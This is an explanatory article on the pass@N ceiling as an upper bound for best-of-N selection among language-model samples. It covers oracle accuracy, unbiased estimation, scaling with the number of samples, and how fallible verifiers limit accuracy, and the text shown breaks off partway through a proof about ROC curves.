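# The pass@N ceiling as a measure of what a better verifier could gain

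## What does the pass@N ceiling measure?

Pass@N is the share of problems that a language model solves in at least one of N attempts. A system that must return one of those attempts cannot be right when all of them are wrong, so pass@N is the highest score that any method of choosing among them can reach. Researchers compare this ceiling with a system's actual score to judge how much a better method of choosing could add.

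The measure exists because a language model can answer the same problem differently on each run, since it generates text by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution. On a hard problem, only some runs are correct. Running the model many times makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but a user normally wants a single answer, so something has to choose which one to return.

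### Choosing one answer from many

The generator is the model that writes the answers, and the candidate pool is the N answers it writes for one problem. A verifier is anything that scores or judges the candidates without seeing the answer key. It may be a second language model instructed to act as a judge, or a set of tests that a model has written for a piece of code. Very often it is a trained reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the usual definition of a reward model as a function from a prompt and a response to a real number, where a higher number means a preferable response. Depending on the training, "preferable" may mean more to human taste in chat replies or more likely to be right in mathematical solutions. Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. It samples N answers, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score.

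Majority voting, also called self-consistency, chooses without a verifier by returning the most frequent final answer in the pool. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The method needs final answers that can match, such as numbers or letters. Code has no equally simple vote because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

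The simplest baseline is pass@1, the expected accuracy of a single sampled answer. It is calculated as the fraction of correct attempts on each problem, averaged over all problems, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) for a visual reasoning benchmark. This equals the expected score of picking a candidate at random from the same pool, so a verifier adds nothing unless it scores higher.

All of these scores require a grader, meaning the answer key or hidden test suite that determines which candidates are correct. The grader is available only during evaluation. Someone who asks a deployed system a real question has no answer key, which is why a verifier is needed.

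### Why no selection rule can beat it

A selector that holds the answer key would return a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one, so its accuracy is pass@N. Many papers call this selector the oracle and its score the oracle accuracy; others call the score coverage. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) gives a two-line proof that no selection rule can do better on the same pool. For each problem, let H be 1 if the pool contains a correct candidate and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the returned candidate is correct and 0 otherwise.

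1. The returned candidate comes from the pool, so Y ≤ H on every problem.
2. Average both sides over the problems: the accuracy of the rule is at most the share of problems with H = 1, which is pass@N.

The argument holds however the verifier works and whether or not the samples are independent. It does assume that the returned answer is one of the samples, so it doesn't cover a system that reads the samples and then writes a new answer.

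The pass@N ceiling is the accuracy best-of-N would reach with a perfect verifier, as Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example using a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K. Single samples were right 20.9% of the time, and the majority vote over 32 samples was right 45.5% of the time. Best-of-32 with a perfect verifier scored 77.2%, the same as pass@32. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one as the training signal in reinforcement learning.

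In this context, "highest threshold" means this ceiling, the highest score that selecting from the candidates can achieve, not a cut-off on verifier scores. The two are easy to confuse because some systems also use such cut-offs. Tomihari and Ichikawa's system, for instance, generates extra candidates when every score in the pool falls below a preset value. Changing that value affects when the system does this, but not the ceiling of the original pool, which depends only on the candidates and the grader.

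### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and the generator answers each one 8 times. All eight answers are correct on 50 problems, and all eight are incorrect on 20. The other 30 are mixed problems, which have both correct and incorrect answers, and 40% of the answers to them are correct. The majority vote returns a correct answer on 15 of the mixed problems, and the verifier does so on 21.

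| How the answer is chosen | 50 all-correct problems | 30 mixed problems | 20 problems with none correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (pass@1) | 50 | 12 on average | 0 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 50 | 15 | 0 | 65% |
| Verifier (best-of-8) | 50 | 21 | 0 | 71% |
| Imaginary perfect selector (pass@8) | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80% |

The four rows differ only in the mixed column, because the choice of rule doesn't matter when a problem's candidates are all right or all wrong. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) drops such problems from its best-of-N test because selection cannot change their results, and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports selection accuracy on mixed problems alone. This is reasonable, but the resulting percentages are not comparable with scores on a whole benchmark. The verifier in the example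 scores 71% by one count and 70% by the other, but the two numbers are close only by coincidence.

Headroom is the ceiling minus the accuracy of the majority vote, or 15 points in the table. The selection gap is the ceiling minus the accuracy of the verifier's picks, or 9 points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls the selection gap the "generation-verification gap", and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses "identifiability gap" for the difference between coverage and what selection achieves.

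This verifier gains 6 of the 15 points between the majority vote and the pass@N ceiling, or 40% of the headroom. Measured from pass@1, it gains 9 of 18 points, or 50%. Both figures describe the same picks on the same pools, so a statement that a verifier "recovers half of the headroom" means little unless the baseline is specified. Papers use different baselines. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures headroom from the majority vote, while *RTSM* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, measures it from the accuracy of the model's single deterministic run.

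*Selecting or Solving?* also reports real values for these four numbers. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos from the Video-Holmes benchmark eight times each. Pass@1 was 55.6%, the vote scored 58.9%, the best verifier (GPT-5.6 Sol) scored 62.0%, and the ceiling was 78.8%. The verifier therefore closed about 16% of the gap between the vote and the ceiling, or about 28% of the gap between pass@1 and the ceiling. These figures slightly overstate what it gained by selecting among the candidates. It watched the video again and sometimes gave an answer that none of the eight candidates contained, and the 62.0% includes those answers when they were right.

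### Splitting the score in two

The accuracy of the returned answers factors into two parts:

returned accuracy = ceiling × selection accuracy on solvable problems

A problem is solvable here if its pool holds at least one correct candidate. In the example, the verifier picks correctly on 71 of the 80 solvable problems, so its selection accuracy is 71/80 = 0.8875. Multiplying this by the pass@N ceiling gives its overall accuracy, 0.80 × 0.8875 = 0.71. The selection accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 50 of the 80 solvable problems have only correct candidates, and a random pick would already score 0.775.

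Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, sets out the same factorisation and warns against averaging each factor across problems before multiplying. The average chance that a fresh pool holds a correct answer, times the average chance that the verifier then finds it, does not in general equal the overall accuracy. Suppose both chances are 1 for an easy problem, while for a hard problem the pool holds a correct answer 20% of the time and the verifier then finds it half the time. The true accuracy is the average of 1 and 0.1, which is 0.55, but multiplying the average coverage of 0.6 by the average selection accuracy of 0.75 gives 0.45. The product is too low because the second average gives the hard problem equal weight, even though its pools rarely hold a correct answer.

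On a limited budget, raising one of the two factors can also lower the other. Emadi gives a made-up example with a budget of 12 units, where each candidate costs 1 unit to generate and has a 20% chance of being correct. One selector costs 0.1 units per candidate and finds a correct answer in 65% of the pools that contain one. The budget then covers ten candidates, for a ceiling of 89.3% and a returned accuracy of 58.0%. A second selector costs 0.8 units per candidate and succeeds in 95% of such pools, but the budget then covers only six candidates. The ceiling drops to 73.8% while the returned accuracy rises to 70.1%, so comparing the two systems by pass@N would favor the less accurate one.

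### Where the measure came from

The comparison between an oracle and a real selector is older than large language models. Researchers made it two decades ago in parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, built a parser that listed its 50 most probable analyses of each sentence, and a second model, the reranker, that picked one. The parser's first choice had an f-score (a graded measure of overlap with the correct analysis) of 89.7, the reranker's picks reached 91.0, and an oracle choosing the best of the 50 would have reached 96.8. The reranker therefore recovered less than a fifth of the gap between the parser's first choice and the oracle. F-scores give partial credit instead of counting right answers, but the comparison works the same way. *Process Reward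 Models That Think* (2025) still cites this paper as a source for best-of-N selection.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which also released GSM8K, brought the idea to mathematical reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions from a generator for every training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. Later work, such as *V-STaR* (2024), calls this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model. Cobbe and colleagues also tracked test@N, the percentage of problems that the generator solves at least once in N guesses. As they trained the generator further, its single-guess accuracy kept improving, but test@100 peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell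 as the model settled on fewer distinct solutions. They stopped after two passes because a verifier can only select a correct solution if the generator has produced one.

The name pass@k comes from code generation, with k in place of N. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the metric from Kulal and colleagues (2019), gave it a more reliable estimator, and pointed out that it equals the score of the best of k samples when chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model from 100 samples raised this to 44.5%, about 17% of the way to the oracle's 77.5%. Chen and colleagues inferred from the high oracle score that ranking by some heuristic could find accurate programs without running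 every sample through the tests.

### What the gap suggests doing

The main practical use of the measure is this inference that a high ceiling makes better selection promising. Saad-Falcon and colleagues interpret a large selection gap as a sign that the generator produces correct answers that the verification strategy fails to pick out. Tomihari and Ichikawa add that a stronger verifier can approach the ceiling, but only generation can raise it. A large gap therefore suggests working on the verifier, and a low ceiling suggests working on the generator. In the 100-problem example, a perfect verifier would add only 9 points, and it could not solve the 20 problems that have no correct candidate.

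The diagnosis depends on which problems are counted. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) applies it to turning machine code back into readable source code, with 100 candidates per input. Across four configurations, the ceiling ranged from 75.7% to 92.7%, and the gap between a random pick and the ceiling ranged from 16.3 to 33.4 points. The paper takes this gap as the size of a selection bottleneck. But the analysis excludes every input for which no candidate compiled, which left 428 of 1,000 inputs in the configuration with the lowest ceiling. If the other 572 are counted as failures, that configuration's ceiling falls from 75.7% to about 32% and its gap shrinks from 16.3 points to about 7, which makes the generator the obvious thing to improve.

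## How is the ceiling estimated, and how far does it depend on the number of samples?

The ceiling for a stored pool is the number of problems that have at least one correct candidate. This count is exact apart from any mistakes by the grader, and it is the right number to compare with the score of a verifier that picked from the same candidates. A second sampling run would give different candidates and a somewhat different count. For example, if the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, a pool of 16 candidates has a 56% chance of containing a correct answer to it. The expected ceiling is the average over all the pools the generator could have produced, and it has to be estimated.

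### The unbiased estimator

Suppose the generator solves a given problem with probability p, independently on each attempt. All k answers in a pool are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected ceiling on this problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The value of p is unknown. The simplest remedy is to draw k answers and score the problem 1 or 0, which is right on average but very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

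pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-answer subsets of the stored answers that contain no correct answer. Take n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8:

1. The 16 stored answers contain C(16, 8) = 12,870 subsets of eight.
2. The 14 wrong answers alone form C(14, 8) = 3,003 of them.
3. The share of all-wrong subsets is 3,003 / 12,870 = 0.233, so the estimate is 0.767.

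The estimator is unbiased because any k distinct stored answers are k independent attempts, so they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected fraction of k-answer subsets with no correct answer is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

Putting the observed success rate, c/n = 0.125, into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, as Chen and colleagues show. Here it gives 1 − 0.875^8 = 0.656, which is 11 points lower. The formula treats the eight answers as drawn with replacement, so the same wrong answer can fill several places in the pool. Chen and colleagues also show that some of the shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the shortfall shrinks as n grows, a model can seem to improve merely because someone sampled more answers from it.

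Drawing more than k answers reduces the noise in the pass@k estimate. On a problem with a true pass@8 of 0.5, a single pool of eight answers scores either 0 or 1, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 16 answers, the estimator's standard deviation falls to about 0.32. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an exact formula for this variance, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least two to four times k answers.

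### Why average accuracy does not determine the ceiling

The estimator has to be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged over the benchmark, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. Averaging the success rates first overstates pass@N whenever some problems are harder than others. Suppose a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With eight samples it almost certainly solves the first and has a 57% chance of solving the second, so the true pass@8 is 0.785. Averaging the success rates first gives 0.5, which would imply a pass@8 of 0.996.

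*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each sample, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With more samples, A's ceiling rises towards 1 but B's stays at 0.5, so a perfect verifier would help A a great deal and wouldn't help B at all.

In general, if f(p) describes how success rates are spread over the benchmark,

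pass@N = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

Bay and Yearick use the convexity of (1 − p)^N, where p is the accuracy on a single problem, to show that pass@N is at most 1 − (1 − s)^N for a given average accuracy s. When N is above 1, pass@N reaches this bound only if every problem is equally hard.

The integral has a closed form when f is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of correct answers per problem then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the share of problems left unsolved is

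1 − pass@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α) for large N

where B and Γ are the standard beta and gamma functions. This is a power law, which falls far more slowly than the exponential (1 − s)^N. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, fitted α = 0.347 and β = 0.601 to success rates on Geometry3K, a benchmark of geometry problems with diagrams. The table compares the ceilings implied by that fit with those of a generator that has the same average accuracy on equally hard problems.

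| Samples per problem | Ceiling with the fitted spread of difficulty | Ceiling if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 97.4% |
| 16 | 73.6% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 83.6% | 100.0% |

With a power law, halving the share of unsolved problems requires 2^(1/α) times as many samples, as Bay and Yearick point out. For the Geometry3K fit that factor is about 7.4, and the next halving requires another 7.4 times as many.

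Experiments had already shown power laws of this kind, which was puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed both patterns in the same data, using the Pythia family of language models on 128 competition mathematics problems. It then proved that, under mild conditions, −log(pass@N) falls as N^(−b) exactly when the density of success rates p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. The quantity −log(pass@N) is close to the share of unsolved problems when that share is small. As N grows, the easier problems get solved and the remaining failures come from ever harder ones.

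The ceiling at large N therefore depends mostly on problems that the generator almost never solves, and a small sample gives little information about those. If all 16 sampled answers to a problem are wrong, the generator's success rate on it could still be as high as 17.1% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), according to Cakiroglu and colleagues.

### The ceiling never falls as samples are added

Adding a candidate to a pool cannot remove a correct one, so the ceiling never falls as the number of samples grows. Bay and Yearick prove that it approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems the generator has no chance of solving.

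*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with at least one of 250. Bay and Yearick reanalysed logs from the same work, which contain 10,000 samples per problem. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 27% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had 48%, but both had a ceiling of 98%, so the ceilings alone would make the two models look equally good.

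A gap between the ceiling and a verifier's score thus means little unless N is stated. Suppose a verifier returns a correct answer on half of the problems, whether it chooses from 8 candidates or from 64. With the ceilings fitted to Geometry3K, its selection gap would be 17 points at N = 8 and 34 points at N = 64. Headroom also grows with N, because majority-vote accuracy levels off while the ceiling keeps rising.

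The choice of N can also reverse a comparison between two generators. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. It recommends reporting the whole pass@N curve, at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples.

The estimator of Chen and colleagues is undefined when k exceeds the number of stored answers, so a ceiling at larger N has to be extrapolated. The usual method fits a straight line to −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the points on that line are not independent, because they come from the same samples, that their variances differ, and that the trend at small k may not dominate at larger k. They instead fit a beta-binomial distribution to the counts of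 correct answers and take more samples from the hardest problems. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 real samples per problem. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extend the approach to mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, but still recommend the direct estimator whenever there are at least k samples per problem. An extrapolated ceiling is weaker evidence than a directly estimated one because it relies on an assumed shape for the distribution of success rates near zero, where the data are thinnest.

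### Temperature and prompt

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the generator always takes the most likely next word fragment and gives the same answer every time, so the ceiling equals pass@1. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but raising it too far makes more of them faulty.

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Prompt wording also matters. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) varied temperature and prompt wording for Codex on the HumanEval programming benchmark, and the combination that was best for pass@1 lost 42.68 points at pass@100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *A Model Can Help Itself* that lower temperatures favoured pass@1 and moderate ones favoured pass@32 on mathematical benchmarks.

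For any single problem, the best temperature is the same at every N, because the setting that gives the highest p also gives the highest 1 − (1 − p)^N. The usual explanation for why the best temperature rises with N, that large pools reward variety, therefore needs qualifying. N changes the weight of the different problems in the benchmark average. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) shows that a larger N shifts weight towards problems that still tend to fail. The best temperature rises if those problems gain more from randomness, but under other conditions it can fall.

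*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) calculates which problems benefit most from an extra sample. It defines a problem's hardness as −1 / ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is the number of attempts that gives about a 63% chance of solving the problem. After N samples, another one helps most on problems whose hardness equals N, and the benefit stays above 37% of that maximum while N is between 0.16 and 3.15 times the hardness. At N = 8, this range covers problems that the generator solves between about 2% and 33% of the time. At N = 100, it covers those solved between about 0.2% and 3% of the time. The ceilings at 8 and 100 samples therefore in effect measure different parts of the benchmark.

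A model can also solve different problems at different temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The ceiling was 60.0% at a temperature of 0.6, and 73.3% when they pooled the answers from temperatures between 0 and 1.2. The pooled figure uses about twelve times as many samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. A fairer comparison is with their run of 13,312 samples at a single temperature. After they discarded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, that run solved no more problems than 1,024 samples had. Compared with that run, spreading the samples over temperatures gained 6.67 points, or two problems. Average accuracy barely changed with temperature, so it didn't reflect the difference.

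Mixing temperatures may matter less than this suggests. Orly and colleagues drew about 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models and three benchmarks. The best possible mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of N. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each N.

### Uncertainty on small benchmarks

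On a benchmark of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A ceiling of 73.3%, or 22 of 30 problems, has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 points either way.

This interval treats the 30 problems as a sample from a larger population of similar ones, which is the appropriate view for predicting how the system will do on new problems. The usual way to compute such an interval is the bootstrap:

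1. Draw as many problems as the benchmark has, with replacement, keeping all the answers to each problem together.
2. Recompute the ceiling on the drawn set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual answers instead would capture only the randomness of the generator on those particular problems, which is usually the smaller source of error. Tironi and colleagues used five real attempts per problem to estimate how 20 models would do on AIME 2025 with 60 attempts, and their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. More answers per problem would help only up to a point. For estimating average accuracy, Bay and Yearick calculate that even 10,000 answers to each problem provide only as much information as about two independent ones, because difficulty varies so much between problems. They advise adding problems rather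 than samples.

The bootstrap for a selection gap should be paired, with both the ceiling and the verifier's score computed from each redrawn set of problems. Li and colleagues use this method to compare models. For the 9-point gap in the earlier 100-problem example, the paired interval runs from about 4 to 15 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval about twice as wide, which would wrongly include zero even though the verifier missed a correct candidate on nine problems.

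### Oracles that choose among models

Some studies compute an oracle over several models instead of several answers, to judge whether it would be worth building a router, a system that sends each problem to the most suitable model. Such an oracle usually chooses models by success rates estimated from a limited number of samples, which introduces a bias that a plain ceiling doesn't have.

These studies also need a standard for when a model can solve a problem. One success in N attempts is a weak standard, because guessing eventually succeeds on tasks with few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues proposed counting the problems on which the model's chance of a correct answer is at least some threshold τ. Cakiroglu and colleagues call this share reliability coverage, which helps to distinguish it from "coverage" as a name for pass@N. If G(τ) is the reliability coverage at threshold τ, then

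pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Pass@k is thus a weighted average of reliability coverage over all thresholds, and the weight moves towards low thresholds as k grows. When the threshold is at most 1/k and each problem has k samples, a single correct answer is enough to meet it, and the estimated reliability coverage equals the ceiling of the stored pool.

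Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, on the same 400 Geometry3K problems, changing only the random seed. They then sampled 16 answers from each version on 240 test problems. With a success-rate threshold of 0.10, a version covered a problem if at least two of its 16 answers were correct. An oracle that chose the version with the highest estimated success rate on each problem had a coverage 0.113 higher than that of the best single version. Taken at face value, this would mean the five versions had different strengths and a perfect router could cover an extra 11% of the problems.

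Most of that gap can arise by chance. Suppose all five versions have a true success rate of 5% on some problem, so that none of them reaches the threshold. Each still has a 19% chance of getting at least two of 16 answers right, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the five does. The oracle then picks a version that passed by chance and counts the problem as covered. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

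To measure the effect, Cakiroglu and colleagues took the 80 right-or-wrong marks on each problem and randomly reassigned them to five groups of 16. This keeps the difficulty of every problem but removes any real difference between the versions. Over 2,000 such shuffles, the average gap was 0.096, so chance reproduced 85% of the apparent advantage. About 7% of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.074). When they used half of the answers to choose the version and the other half to score it, the gap shrank to 0.020. With 64 new answers per version, the observed gap was 0.058, compared with 0.047 from shuffling. None of the routers they tested produced a detectable gain.

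The study doesn't rule out small real differences. With 16 answers per version, the test detected a simulated true gap of about 0.05 only half the time. But the method can find specialization. After longer training on two different datasets, the gap between two versions was 0.054, compared with 0.032 from re-dealing, and none of the 2,000 re-deals matched the observed value.

The winner's curse doesn't affect the ceiling of a single stored pool in the same way, because the oracle selects an answer that the grader has marked correct, not a model based on its estimated success rate. If two of the 16 candidates are correct, a perfect verifier could return one of them, even if the generator produced them by luck. The measured ceiling varies by chance from pool to pool, but it is an unbiased estimate of the expected ceiling at that N.

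The bias returns when someone measures the ceiling at ten temperatures or with ten prompts and reports the highest result. As in the Geometry3K study, the remedy is to choose the setting on one set of samples and measure its ceiling on another. A pool of answers from several models should be compared with the same number of answers from the best single model. For example, five models with 16 answers each form a pool of 80, whose ceiling is an exact count. Comparing it with the ceiling of only 16 answers from the best model would attribute gains from the extra samples to the variety of the models.

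## How much of the ceiling can a fallible verifier reach?

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers can stay far below the ceiling no matter how many samples the generator draws. A larger pool contains more correct answers but also more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The balance between these correct and wrong answers limits accuracy.

### Yes-or-no verifiers

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, independently for each candidate. The system returns a random accepted candidate, and fails if the verifier rejects all N.

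1. A candidate is both correct and acceptable to the verifier with probability pt, and both wrong and acceptable with probability (1 − p)f. The verifier therefore accepts any given candidate with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f.
2. It accepts at least one of the N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
3. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability pt/s, however many others the verifier accepts.

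Multiplying the last two gives

accuracy = (pt / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

which rises with N towards the limit pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to pools drawn from several generators.

If p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then pt = 0.18 and s = 0.26, so the limit is 0.18/0.26, or 69.2%. The last column shows the results if the system guesses at random when the verifier rejects everything.

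| Samples | Ceiling | Accuracy if rejecting all counts as failure | Accuracy with a random guess instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

With 32 samples the pool almost always contains a correct answer, yet the system returns a wrong one three times in ten.

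Among accepted candidates, the odds of being correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. Here the generator's odds are 1 to 4 and the verifier multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 4. An accuracy of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so t/f would have to be 76. With t still at 0.9, the verifier could accept only about 1.2% of wrong answers.

Reducing false accepts raises the limit here much more than reducing false rejects. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the limit would rise only from 69.2% to 71.4%, whereas halving the false-accept rate f to 5% would raise it to 81.8%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that false accepts impose a limit below 100%, while false rejects alone only increase the number of samples needed. The paper also lists error rates for five process reward models, which judge each step of a solution separately.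 Four of the five accepted more than 40% of the wrong steps, but these rates can't go straight into the formula, which needs rates for whole answers.

False rejects matter when there are few samples. In an example from Iyengar, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of the real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified with a single attempt at each. Filtering its patches through a language-model verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

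The limit also depends heavily on problem difficulty. If p is 5% instead of 20%, the ceiling with 32 samples is still 81%, but the same verifier levels off at 32%. False accepts therefore hurt accuracy most on the rarely solved problems that account for the ceiling's growth at large N.

The limit for a whole benchmark depends on how the verifier's errors are spread across problems, not just on its average error rates. Suppose all problems have p = 0.2 and t = 0.9, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers overall. If it accepts 10% on every problem, the limit is 69.2%. If it accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest, the limit is 91.8%.

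### Asking the verifier more than once

Running the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict reduces false accepts if its errors are random, but not if it accepts the same wrong answer every time.

Iyengar shows that extra calls lower the limit exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. The data came from eight language-model judges that had marked 100 answers to each problem, and each call went to a judge chosen at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls changed final accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

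On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted larger gains, of 3.7 and 10.0 points, because it did not account for how those rates varied with question difficulty.

### Unit tests as verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made the same argument earlier for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They studied systems that write programs until one passes a set of unit tests. They used the original tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same tasks as the grader. For example, one wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed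 the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. If the original tests had also been the grader, the verifier would have looked perfect.

Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from most models and 50 per MBPP task. They found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. For several models, the passing programs were right less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so resampling with those tests could not bring these models level with GPT-4o, however many samples were drawn.

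Iyengar, using their HumanEval samples, reports a seemingly opposite result: the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measures f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose the weak model had a single-sample accuracy of 10% and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, despite the strong model's much higher f.

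The share of accepted programs that are wrong also rises with the number of attempts needed to find one that passes. Although the attempts are independent, a long run of rejections is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.02, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 as before. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 76% of the time, while one accepted on the tenth, after nine rejections, is correct 17% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics when human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. Accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more samples.

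Whether to keep sampling therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Another attempt is worthwhile if pt exceeds the probability of a false accept, (1 − p)f, times the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts on HumanEval, assuming computation was free. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and it was zero when the harm was large enough.

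### Graded scores and the ROC curve

A reward model becomes a yes-or-no verifier when it accepts only answers that score above a threshold. A lower threshold accepts more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The ROC curve plots one point for each threshold, with the false-accept rate f on the horizontal axis and the true-accept rate t on the vertical axis. The strictest thresholds lie near the bottom left corner and the most lenient near the top right. Random scores produce a diagonal line, and a perfect verifier's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top.

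The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is a common summary of a verifier's quality, but the shape of the curve matters more for selection.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 conference, prove that p and the ROC curve for a given problem completely determine the accuracy of best-of-N. The argument is short:

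1. Take one candidate. It is wrong with probability 1 − p.
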